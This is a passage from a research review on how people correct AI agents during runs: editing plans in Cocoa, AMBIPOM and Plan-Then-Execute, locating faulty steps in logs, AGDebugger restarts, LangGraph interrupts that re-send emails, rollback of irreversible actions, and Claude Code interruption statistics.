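A correction has to be right before it can rescue a run, which is the third of the five conditions. Most participants in the 12-person study of Magentic-UI changed the agent's plan, but its results don't show how many of their changes were correct. Three other studies looked more closely at people editing plans. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Cocoa*, built a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built AMBIPOM, which draws the plan as a graph. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, compared people who could edit an agent's plan with people who had to accept it. (Zeyu He led the AMBIPOM study and Gaole He led *Plan-Then-Execute*.)

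| | Cocoa | AMBIPOM | Plan-Then-Execute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 16 researchers in a lab study, 7 of whom then used it for a week | 13 people at an industry research lab | 248 people recruited online |
| Tasks | Open questions from their own projects | Eight questions, most with a checkable answer | Six simulated errands, such as booking flights |
| Comparison | A chat window with the same agent | The same system with fewer editing tools | Editing the plan or not, and overseeing the run or not |
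| Main measures | Ratings, use of time, counts of edits | Correct answers, completeness of the plan, effort | Correct results, quality of the plan, trust |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |

### What one edit does to the other steps

Before building Cocoa, Feng and colleagues spent an hour with each of nine PhD students, going through their project documents and watching them plan with a chatbot. The documents already contained goals, to-do lists and notes on progress. The students wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves, and one said "the process is as helpful as the final result".

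Cocoa puts the plan in the researcher's document. The researcher highlights a question, the agent suggests several plans, and the chosen one becomes a bulleted list that the researcher can edit like any other text. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the researcher or the agent, and the agent waits when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. The researcher can run the whole plan or one step at a time, and pause after a step. They can also edit a step's output, for example by removing an irrelevant paper.

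An edit to one step can leave later steps without the input they need. Suppose step 2 collects a few key papers and step 3 searches for similar ones. If the researcher changes step 2 to list prominent authors, step 3 has no papers to start from. Cocoa detects this kind of mismatch, removes the later steps and writes new ones. It did so 14 times in the lab study, where participants edited 28 steps.

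If part of the plan has already run, the researcher can edit and rerun a step, and the agent then reruns the rest with the new output. In the library example, this would replace the merged table that the person otherwise has to remember to delete. However, replanning discards the old steps, and some participants wanted to keep them because their outputs were still useful.

In AMBIPOM, each box in the graph is a subtask for one of four agents, which handle code, mathematics, web search and common-sense reasoning. Arrows show which results feed into which subtasks. He et al. use three distinctions to describe ways of changing such a plan.

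1. Direct edits or language feedback. The person can change the graph by hand, or write a message and let a language model revise it.
2. The whole plan or a selected part. If the person selects some boxes before writing a message, the model sees only those boxes and their inputs and outputs. It has to keep the connections to the rest of the plan, which stays as it was.
3. Small edits or larger operations. A small edit changes a single box or arrow. A merge combines several boxes into one, a split divides one box into several, and a replan rewrites the selection or the whole graph. The person can merge and split by hand or have the model do it.

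One of the study's questions asks for the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. If the plan has a single box for looking up all the chapter counts, the person could split it into one box per book. They could do this by hand, press a button that has the model do it, or describe the change in a message.

The person therefore controls how much of the plan a change can affect. A small direct edit doesn't change the other boxes, so the person has to fix any arrows and inputs that no longer fit. A message about the whole plan can change any part of it.

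The plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* were numbered lists, and the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, such as a bank transfer. People could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before the run. Those who oversaw the run could approve, correct or replace each action the agent proposed, but they could no longer change the plan.

### Which changes people made

In Cocoa's lab study, participants completed 86 plan steps. They edited about a third of them, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4. They spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output, compared with 54% when they used the chat window. They spent 15% of the session changing outputs or doing steps themselves, compared with 3% asking the agent to revise its output when they used the chat window.

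Many participants ran the plan one step at a time. Two of them checked and corrected the agent's list of papers before letting it continue, which is close to pausing, inspecting, editing and resuming. Another said running the later steps would be a waste if an early one was wrong.

Most people in the lab gave every step to the agent, some because they were curious what it would do and some because they were short on time. The seven people who used Cocoa for a week kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments, running experiments and reading papers closely. One often kept the last step, which concerned the project's main innovation, because they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before.

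AMBIPOM's users typically sent a message to make a broad change and then repaired the details by hand. When asked for their favourite method, five chose merging and splitting with the model's help, four chose messages about a selected part, and four chose messages about the whole plan. Nobody chose editing by hand. Participants using the basic tools rated it a closer match to what they intended than messages (6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.6), but it was more work.

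In 169 of the 178 messages, people told the model what to do, such as splitting a particular step. They described what was wrong in only nine. A person who gives an instruction has to diagnose the problem themselves, and if they misunderstand it, a model that follows the instruction will make the wrong change. Describing the symptom instead would give the model a chance to find a different cause.

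One participant compared sending a message about the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would ruin the plan. A separate experiment by He and colleagues suggests that this risk is small. They took 200 good plans, broke them in 1,150 ways and gave a language model the right instruction for each repair. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average for every type of repair.

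Restricting the model to a selected part of the plan kept the other steps unchanged but produced worse plans. On mathematics problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan and 55% when it saw only the selected part. The difference was largest when the repair was to merge boxes side by side in the graph (76% versus 2%) or to add a missing step (86% versus 13%). Showing the model the whole plan but letting it change only the selected part raised the 55% to 66%. A person who knows the right correction but not exactly where it belongs would probably do better to ask the model to revise the whole plan.

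### When edits repaired a plan and when they damaged it

*Plan-Then-Execute* is the only one of the three studies with a comparison group that couldn't edit the plan. It assigned 121 people to edit plans and 127 to accept them, and about half of each group also oversaw the run. Three of the six plans were flawed and three were good. The authors scored each plan from 1 to 5. The success rates below are calculated from the published figures and combine people who did and didn't oversee the run.

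| Task | Plan as given | Plan after editing | Correct without editing | Correct with editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 12% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 75% | 70% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 43% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 92% | 79% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 94% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 15% | 12% |

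Editing made a statistically significant difference to the success rate in two tasks, raising it for the currency exchange and lowering it for the alarms.

The currency plan put two transactions in one step. The agent carried out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. None of the 127 people who had to accept the plan got a correct result. Of these, 64 oversaw the run, but they couldn't add a step for the missing transaction even if they noticed it. Among those who could edit the plan, about 14 of 121 got a correct result. This fault was easier to fix than most, because the tutorial had explained the one-action rule and the editor had a button for splitting steps.

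The alarm plan needed no changes, but some people edited it anyway. Of those who edited the plan and didn't oversee the run, 75% got a correct result, compared with 95% of those who neither edited the plan nor oversaw the run. When He and colleagues excluded the plans that editing had made worse, the 75% rose to 94%, so bad edits explain nearly all of the loss. At least 12 of the 61 people in that group must therefore have damaged the plan. Across both groups of editors, about 16 fewer people succeeded than would have with the unedited plan, slightly more than the 14 rescues in the currency task.

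Editing didn't improve the other two flawed plans either. The currency plan covered the right actions but grouped them wrongly. The plans for the credit card and the TV repair contained steps that could lead the agent to choose the wrong action. To recognise that kind of fault, a person would have to understand how the agent interprets a step.

The editing interface may have caused some of the damage. People used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding (183) and splitting (126) combined. Deleting a step also deleted all the details listed under it, and participants asked for an undo function. Some found the plans too detailed, so they may have removed information that the agent needed. The analysis excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the published figures slightly understate how often people damage plans.

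Correcting the agent during the run worked better for the trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. About 28 of the 124 people who oversaw the run got a correct result, compared with 6 of the 124 who didn't. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that stepping in can rescue a failing run. But more than three quarters of the people who oversaw the run still got a wrong result, even though they could replace any action.

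Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% when people neither edited the plan nor oversaw the run. It was 53% when they only oversaw the run, 47% when they only edited the plan, and 56% when they did both. These differences were not statistically significant.

The AMBIPOM study also checked final answers. Each participant worked on eight plans that could contain errors. For four of them, participants had only basic tools, which let them make small direct edits and send messages about the whole plan. For the other four, they could also use the larger operations and send messages about a selected part. They got 37 of 52 answers right with the basic tools and 33 of 52 with the full set. A difference of four answers among 13 people could easily be chance, but the extra tools didn't produce a large improvement. Participants performed about 45 operations with the full set and about 30 with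 the basic tools, and took about the same time with each.

Nobody ran the original plans without edits, so it's unclear how many of the correct answers were due to the participants' edits. The finished plans contained nearly all the essential steps, scoring 2.9 out of 3 with the basic tools and 2.8 with the full set. About a third of the answers were still wrong. The score measures whether the steps are present, so a plan with the wrong formula could still score well, and the agents could also make mistakes while carrying out a good plan.

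### Trust and checking

People trusted bad plans almost as readily as good ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the currency plan never produced a correct outcome for participants who had to accept it, yet 89% of those who didn't oversee the run and 80% of those who did said they trusted it to do so. Being able to edit plans didn't significantly improve people's judgement of them in any task, and made it worse in the alarm task. Participants who could edit plans were also less confident in them and found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

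The study counted trust in a plan as justified only if the plan had the top score of 5, which is too strict in some cases. The credit card plan scored 3, but it produced a correct result in 78% of the runs without human involvement, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust because it failed every time.

In the AMBIPOM study, participants checked less as they got tired. Early in a session, they recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results, but later they often accepted answers that looked plausible. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. The participants used language models daily and said they usually verified the output.

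He and colleagues also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7 during the study. But the first figure measures trust in information from language models in general, and the second measures trust in the model's merges and splits. People could have trusted the merges and splits more from the start, so the figures don't show that their trust grew. The authors suggest that software should preview the effects of an edit and warn about disconnected steps before applying it. This would catch a broken arrow but probably not a wrong formula.

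### How often the edits were right

None of the three studies reports what share of edits were correct. The closest figure is from the currency task, where 12% of editors succeeded. They had to notice the fault, correct it and complete the run, so at least 12% of editors did each of these. Nobody recorded how many editors noticed the fault, so it's unclear whether most missed it or saw it and failed to fix it.

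This is much lower than the invented figures in the first section, where the person arrived at a right correction in 57% of failing runs. The gap may be partly because the currency editors had only a plan to read, while someone watching a run can also see results, such as a tiny library branch with 90,000 visits. In the trip to Japan, where people could see what the agent was about to do, oversight rescued about 19% of the runs that would otherwise have failed.

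Even a strong language model has difficulty finding the right correction. He et al. collected 51 faulty plans written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and used GPT-5.4 in place of a person to give feedback. Feedback on the whole plan led to correct answers in about 20 cases, compared with one case for feedback on a selected part. Many of the plans had several connected faults, so repairing one part wasn't enough.

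In their study of Cocoa, Feng and colleagues measured preferences and behaviour. They couldn't measure a success rate, because participants' research questions had no answer key. Participants gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for ease of steering, compared with 3 for the chat window, but rated the two about equally useful. They deleted only 16% of the items the agent produced, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that its output was reasonably precise. That is weak evidence, because people also leave mistakes in place when they don't notice them.

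AMBIPOM and *Plan-Then-Execute* both measured task success, but only *Plan-Then-Execute* can show what editing changed. Its agent ran on a model that was old when the study appeared, and newer models write fewer flawed plans. When He and colleagues had three models write plans for the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans, GPT-4o-mini 28 and GPT-5-mini 5. With a better planner, people will more often edit plans that already work, like the alarm plan. People who edit only after seeing something specific go wrong should do less damage than the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, who saw an editor for every plan and earned a small bonus for each good plan.

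## Finding the error in the log and restarting from an earlier step

Someone who suspects that a run has gone wrong still has to find the step that caused it. In the library example, this meant tracing a strange number back to a note about a column. That is easy with a five-step plan but much harder with a log of a hundred messages. If software could identify that step, the person could concentrate on correcting it and restart the agent from just before the mistake.

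### Naming the decisive step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find the error in a failed run's log, a task they call failure attribution. The model reads the log of a run by a team of agents and names the agent and the step responsible for the failure.

Runs often contain several mistakes, and some do no harm. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. They imagine replacing the action at step *t* with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps alone and adjusting the later ones so that they are correct too. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts:

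$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

where *τ* is the original run, *τ*<sup>(*t*)</sup> is the run with step *t* corrected, and *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

The definition assumes that the later steps are correct, so it also assumes that the last two of the five conditions, uptake and finishing, are met. An agent given the right correction at the decisive step could still fail. Taken literally, the definition would also select a harmless early slip, because correcting the later steps would remove the real cause as well. In practice, three experts read the logs and judged which mistake was serious enough to cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any reruns to check those judgements.

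Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures on questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark. Most come from small teams of agents that a program assembled, with logs of at most ten steps. The rest come from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with much the same agents as Magentic-UI, and have logs of 5 to 130 steps.

The experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes each, which is longer than a typical 20-minute ResearStudio run. They sometimes had to visit the websites the agent had used to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

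Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it labeled a mistake. In the third, a binary search, it chose which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this with the chosen half until one step was left. The table shows how often each method identified the right step, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original question.

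| | Short logs, answer known | Short logs, answer unknown | Magentic-One logs, answer known | Magentic-One logs, answer unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The best method, reading step by step, found the faulty step an average of 14.2% of the time across the four columns, compared with 11.6% for a random guess. All three methods did worse than guessing on short logs when the task's answer was unknown, and a person correcting a live run doesn't usually know the answer. The model was better at naming the responsible agent, getting it right in 53.5% of cases after reading the whole log. That may help a developer decide which agent to improve, but the user still has many steps to search.

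Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero for logs of 93 steps or more. Combining two of the methods raised accuracy to 12.3% on the Magentic-One logs but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The study's two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, reached 13.8% and 6.9% on the Magentic-One logs. Newer models probably do better, though even GPT-5.4 often failed at the related task of getting a faulty plan repaired in the AMBIPOM experiments.

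The models also had an advantage over a person watching a live run, because they had the information that the run had failed and a record of everything that followed from the mistake.

An approximate location for the mistake may be enough for a restart. On the Magentic-One logs, when the model read the whole log, it picked a step within five of the right one 43% of the time. Restarting from before the mistake makes the agent repeat some good work, but restarting from after it leaves the mistake in the context. Someone who is unsure should therefore go back further than seems necessary, as long as the agent did nothing in between that it shouldn't repeat.

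### AGDebugger

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for restarting a run from an earlier step. The researchers began by interviewing five Microsoft developers, who described agents that made a reasonable plan, carried out the first steps correctly and then got stuck. To test a fix, they had to restart the whole run and wait for the agents to reach the same point, and the error didn't always come back. The developers wanted to return to the last moment when the agents were making progress.

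AGDebugger shows every message between the agents. The user can pause the run, send a new message to one agent or to all of them, or process the waiting messages one at a time. They can also edit an old message. AGDebugger then restores each agent to its state just before that message, starts a new session and continues from the edited version. It keeps the old session and shows the two in side-by-side columns, so the user can see where they diverge. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted this ability to restart from an earlier point.

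Editing an old message has an advantage over correcting a plan file, which usually leaves the old plan in the agent's context. In AGDebugger, the edited message replaces the original, and the new session leaves out everything after it. In the library example, the agent would no longer have 90,000 in its context.

AGDebugger can restore the agents only approximately. For the web-browsing agent, a checkpoint records the page's address and scroll position, but not the state of the page's scripts or the website's server. Epperson and colleagues call this a "good enough" policy and expect the agents to look at where they are and carry on.

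The user study used two GAIA questions that the Magentic-One agents consistently got wrong. The first was how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The second was which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The logs contained 71 and 90 messages.

In the first part, six people looked for the errors. Each used AGDebugger for one question and a plain version, without resets or the overview of sessions, for the other. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Five of them preferred AGDebugger. It made corrections easier to try, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions.

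In the second part, eight new participants received a list of the errors from the first part and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer on one of the questions. They edited 24 messages:

- 14 edits made an instruction more specific. One participant replaced a request to find the player with the most walks with an instruction to sort the table by walks and read the first row.
- Five simplified an instruction, for example by asking only for the player's name and leaving the at bats for later.
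- Five changed the plan, for example by suggesting that the agents use a Python library of baseball statistics instead of searching the web.

Two of the eight participants got the right answer. All eight participants had help that an ordinary user lacks, including the list of errors and a display marking each session as right or wrong, and they could keep trying until time ran out. This is still an improvement over the agents alone, which consistently failed these questions. But Epperson and colleagues don't report how often an unedited restart from the same message would have succeeded, so the extra attempts could explain some of the improvement.

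Both successful participants edited messages near the start of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that earlier messages in a long context may influence a model more than a late correction does. Two cases can't establish this, and the edits could also have worked because an early edit removes more of the faulty work.

Several edits that seemed reasonable failed. Some participants told the browsing agent to visit three websites and then respond, but its builders had designed it to do one thing per instruction. Another participant, after several rounds of editing, added a sentence in capital letters telling the agents not to summarise the whole page. Participants also had trouble telling whether an edit had worked, because the same message can lead to a different run each time. Running the same edit several times would help them judge its effect, but they would have to wait longer.

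Participants nevertheless gave the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness. They were developers and researchers who wanted to understand the agents, and a failed restart can help with that, though it is less useful to someone who just needs the answer.

### What LangGraph saves and what it runs again

Developers can build pausing and restarting into their own agents with LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain. A LangGraph agent is a graph of nodes. Each node is a piece of code that reads a shared state, does some work and returns changes to that state. For example, one node might call the model, and another might run the tools the model asked for.

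LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each round of nodes. According to LangChain's *StateSnapshot*, a checkpoint contains the current values in the state, the nodes due to run next, the time it was created, and a reference to the previous checkpoint. The state holds whatever the developer chose to put there, such as the messages so far or the text of a draft. The checkpoint doesn't include files on disk or rows in a company's database unless the developer copies them into the state.

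To pause, the developer calls a function named `interrupt` inside a node. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes what happens next:

1. The function stops the node, and LangGraph saves the state.
2. The person sees whatever the developer passed to the function, such as a question or a draft.
3. The run waits for as long as necessary.
4. The person replies, and the reply becomes the value that `interrupt` returns to the node's code.

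The code determines how the reply is used. If the node returns it as a change to the state, LangGraph combines it with the existing state using a reducer, a rule the developer can set for each part of the state. In LangChain's examples, a corrected draft replaces the old one, while a new message is added to the end of the message list. A correction sent as a message therefore leaves the earlier messages in place, as it does in other agents.

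With `interrupt`, the developer decides in advance where the run can stop, whereas a person using ResearStudio can press pause at any time. LangGraph also lets a run be stopped from outside, which LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends for shutting down servers. LangGraph finishes the node that is running, saves a checkpoint and then stops. Yang and Weng left open what happens to a running step when someone pauses ResearStudio. In LangGraph, because the running node finishes, a stop request can't prevent an email if the node that sends it has already started.

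When the run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from the beginning, so any code before the `interrupt` runs again. Earlier nodes don't run again, because LangGraph has already saved their results.

### An email that goes out twice

Suppose a developer builds the library agent in LangGraph and writes one node that emails the finished page to the twelve branch managers and then asks the person to check it:

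```python
def share_page(state):
    send_email(managers, state["page"])
    page = interrupt("Please correct the page if needed")
    return {"page": page}
```

The agent has confused loans with visits, so the first line of `share_page` emails the managers a page with the wrong figures. The next line pauses the run. The person spots the mistake, writes a corrected page and resumes the run. LangGraph then restarts `share_page` from the first line, so the managers get a second email.

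That second email has the wrong figures too, because the node sends it one line before `interrupt` returns the corrected page, when the state still contains the old one. The node then saves the corrected page but never emails it. If the node asked the person two questions instead of one, each reply would restart it, and the managers would get three emails.

The fix is to ask first and send from a separate node:

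```python
def review_page(state):
    page = interrupt({"question": "Please correct the page if needed",
                      "page": state["page"]})
    return {"page": page}

def send_page(state):
    send_email(managers, state["page"])
    return {}
```

When the person replies, only `review_page` runs again, and repeating it does no harm. `send_page` then sends the corrected page once.

LangChain also suggests wrapping an action such as sending an email in a "task". LangGraph saves the result of a finished task and, when the run resumes, reuses it instead of repeating the action. In the first version of the code, this would prevent the second email, but the first would still go out before anyone had checked the page.

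Neither fix prevents duplicate emails if the agent crashes partway through, after emailing five managers, and the node or task has to start over. LangChain recommends idempotency keys for this. Each email would carry a unique identifier, and the mail service would ignore any email whose identifier it had already seen.

In another of LangChain's examples, the email tool pauses before sending. The person can then approve the email, cancel it, or change its recipient, subject or text. This is more useful than Magentic-UI's action guard, which accepts only yes or no.

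The example can still go wrong if the model issues two email requests at once, because a single node handles all the requests in turn. The person approves the first email, the tool sends it, and the node pauses for the second. When the person approves the second, the node restarts from the top, reuses the saved approval for the first email and sends it again. The example only prints a line of text instead of sending an email, but a developer who copied it and added a real mail service would have this problem.

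Developers find the rule awkward. One of them asked on LangChain's forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, whether a node can check if it is resuming. The developer wrote that splitting every such node in two "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". They had found an internal flag that switches on when a node resumes, but it also switches on when LangGraph retries a node after an error.

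Outside information, such as prices and stock levels, may change during a long pause, so LangChain advises rereading it before acting on it. In the library case, a branch might have uploaded a new spreadsheet over the weekend.

LangGraph can also go back further than the last pause. LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes restarting from any earlier checkpoint, with the state as it was or with changes. All the nodes after that checkpoint then run again and repeat any requests to outside services. If the person returns to the merging step after `send_page` has run, the managers will get another email. It should have the right figures, but it won't explain why they differ from those in the first email, because the restored state has no record that the agent sent it.

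### Actions that a restart can't undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) offer a theory of this problem in *Revisable by Design*. They divide an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is what is in the agent's context, and software can always restore it by cutting the context back to an earlier point. The world state is everything the agent has changed outside its context, and whether software can restore it depends on the action. They sort actions into four classes, shown here with examples from the library case.

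| Class | Library example | What is left after restoring the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idempotent (changes nothing) | Reading a spreadsheet | Nothing |
| Reversible | Creating the merged table | The file, until someone deletes it |
| Compensable | Emailing the page | Twelve emails, which a correction can offset but not remove |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a spreadsheet | A missing file |

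LangChain uses "idempotent" differently, for any action that has the same result when repeated. Setting a record to "pending" is idempotent in that sense, but it changes something outside the agent, so it doesn't belong in the first row.

If the user changes the task, some of the agent's earlier actions may conflict with the new instructions. Zhai and colleagues describe the loss from adapting as the loss from compensating for such actions plus the value of the work the agent discards. The first part can't be zero once the agent has taken a conflicting compensable action. After a conflicting irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. A better model can't change this afterwards, which Zhai and colleagues summarise as "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Developers can reduce the loss beforehand by providing tools whose effects are easier to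 undo or by putting risky steps last, as the library agent does with its email.

They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are in the first two classes. They claim that if the ratio is *ρ*, a run of *n* steps will contain on average at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* actions with unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because the ratio counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. If one of the library agent's four tools sends email, the formula gives an average of at least five such actions in a 20-step run, but the agent sends only one email, at the end.

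### Rolling back to the first conflict

Their method, the Revision Absorber, responds to a new instruction in three stages. First, a language model checks each compensable or irreversible action in the log against the new instruction, stopping at the first conflict. Next, the method undoes or compensates for everything from that action onwards. Finally, it cuts the context back to just before the conflict and asks the agent to plan the rest. It also gives the agent a description of the current state of the world, which would help with the unexplained second email, since the agent would know that the managers already had a page.

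Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to this point takes the least work, assuming that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new instruction and that going back further never takes less work. The first assumption fits cases where the user has changed their mind, but not cases where the agent has made a factual mistake.

In the library case, the mistake is a note in a plan and a merged table, both reversible. If the person reports it before the email goes out, the Absorber finds no conflict and doesn't roll back. If they report it afterwards, the Absorber returns to just before the email and leaves the wrong table in place. The agent would have to work out for itself that it needed to repeat the merge. To repair a mistake like this, the software would have to go back to the decisive step, as Zhang and colleagues define it, which models found so hard to identify.

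In the second stage, the Absorber also compensates for every compensable action after the first conflict, including those that are still right. An agent could cancel a good hotel booking because it came after a bad restaurant booking. A more selective method could avoid this. The published algorithm also undoes actions in the order the agent took them, but actions that build on one another usually need to be undone in the opposite order. For example, software can't normally remove a folder before the files inside it.

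To test the method, Zhai and colleagues created StreamBench, which has three kinds of task: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. Each takes 12 to 15 steps. In every run, the user made a change that contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, and a language model scored each result from 1 to 5 for how well it met the revised instructions. The table shows averages over 144 runs for each response.

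| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier steps discarded | Total steps | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Know about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,000 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.4 | 30.2 | 117,000 |
| Roll back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 | 27.6 | 137,000 |
| Add it to the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

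Zhai and colleagues emphasise that the Absorber matched a full restart on quality while discarding about a fifteenth as many steps. The small difference in quality could be due to chance. The Absorber kept about ten more steps of earlier work than a full restart did, but its whole run was fewer than three steps shorter and used 17% more tokens. It would still be the better choice when the earlier steps are slow, or when undoing them means cancelling a booking for a fee.

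The comparison with carrying on is more relevant here, because an agent carries on when a person pauses it, types a new instruction and presses resume. Rolling back scored 0.29 points higher than carrying on in these runs, and 0.33 points higher (95% interval 0.13 to 0.52) in a larger set that Zhai and colleagues also analysed. The advantage was greatest when the user narrowed the task, with rolling back scoring 2.72 and carrying on 1.92. When the user only added a requirement, the two scored the same. The advantage was smaller with other models, at 0.18 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini.

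These are quality scores, so they don't give a recovery rate. Even the agent that knew about the change from the start averaged only 3.79, so many of the shortcomings were unrelated to the correction.

StreamBench simulated its emails, bookings and payments, and Zhai and colleagues leave tests with live services for future work. This matters most for compensation, the part that depends on the outside world. In the simulation, an agent can send a correction, and the judge can read it and give credit. In a real library, some of the managers may already have forwarded the first page, and others may never open the second email.

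## How users interrupt Claude Code

Most of the evidence so far comes from prototypes and from studies with at most 248 participants. Claude Code is a commercial product, so Anthropic can count how often users interrupt it during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports those counts and figures for agents that other companies run on Anthropic's models. The data show how often and why people interrupt, but not whether interrupting helps.

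### Stopping the agent or sending a message

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways to correct the agent during a run. Pressing Esc stops the agent immediately and cancels the tool call in progress. The agent keeps its work so far and waits for a new instruction. The user can also type a correction and press Enter without stopping the agent, which reads the message after the current tool calls finish and before its next step.

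Esc is the better choice when the current action is the problem. But a cancelled command may already have done part of its work. If someone pressed Esc while the library agent was emailing the page to the branch managers, some of them might already have received it and others not.

Anthropic's *Interactive mode* covers tools for inspecting a run. One shortcut opens the detailed activity log, and another shows up to five items from the agent's task list. With `/btw`, the user can ask a side question while the agent keeps working. In the library case, the person could ask which column the visits came from, and the answer "total" would reveal the mistake. The agent answers only from what's already in its context, so it couldn't check the spreadsheet. The exchange also stays out of the conversation, so the person would still have to send the correction.

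### Editing the plan before the work starts

In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the project's files until the person approves the plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the person can approve it, ask for changes, or press Ctrl+G to edit it in a text editor.

The plan is an ordinary text file. The programmer Armin Ronacher found in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) that the software reads the plan back from disk when planning ends. An edit made before then should reach the agent. Ronacher also complained that users never see the file because it is hidden in a folder. The default folder is `~/.claude/plans`, and the `plansDirectory` setting can move it into the project, according to *File & Directory Handling*, an unofficial copy of the settings documentation.

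Claude Code's plan mode is for editing the plan before the run, whereas ResearStudio's users edit it during the run. A person can still change the plan file later. When a file the agent has read changes on disk, Claude Code adds a note to the agent's context, which is one of the four remedies for stale context that Liu and colleagues list. Anthropic doesn't say whether the note includes the new text, so it's safer to tell the agent to read the plan again.

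Some users of Cursor, a rival coding tool, have also had trouble with where it stores plans. In the Cursor forum post *Plan files location*, one user objected that Cursor kept plans outside the project, where colleagues couldn't share them. In *Plan mode output cannot be easily shared between environments*, another user couldn't open a plan from the isolated environment where the work had to happen, and reported that Cursor didn't allow edits to plan files. These are individual complaints, and Cursor may have changed since.

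### Going back and resuming

Claude Code saves a checkpoint at each prompt that starts a turn (the agent's work from one prompt until it stops). Users can later restore the files, the conversation or both to that point. If one prompt led to 60 actions and the mistake was the 50th, the nearest earlier checkpoint is before the first action. AGDebugger, by contrast, let users restart from any message.

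Restoring only the conversation would remove the library agent's note about the wrong column, if the note were in the context, but would leave the merged table on disk. Restoring the files as well might not remove the table. According to Anthropic, rewinding doesn't undo a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file. An agent merging twelve spreadsheets would probably run a script from the shell, so the person would have to delete the table by hand. Anthropic also warns that rewinding usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code gives parts of a task.

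Users can also close the program and resume the session later. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* states that Claude Code doesn't rerun a tool call that was in progress when the program ended. This avoids the automatic second email in the LangGraph example, but somebody has to check whether the first one was sent.

A user can try a correction in a branch, which is a copy of the conversation that leaves the original intact. A session saves the conversation but not the project's files, so both conversations work on the same files unless the user gives each its own copy of the project.

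### How often people step in

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that about one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

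People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people changed a setting they disliked.

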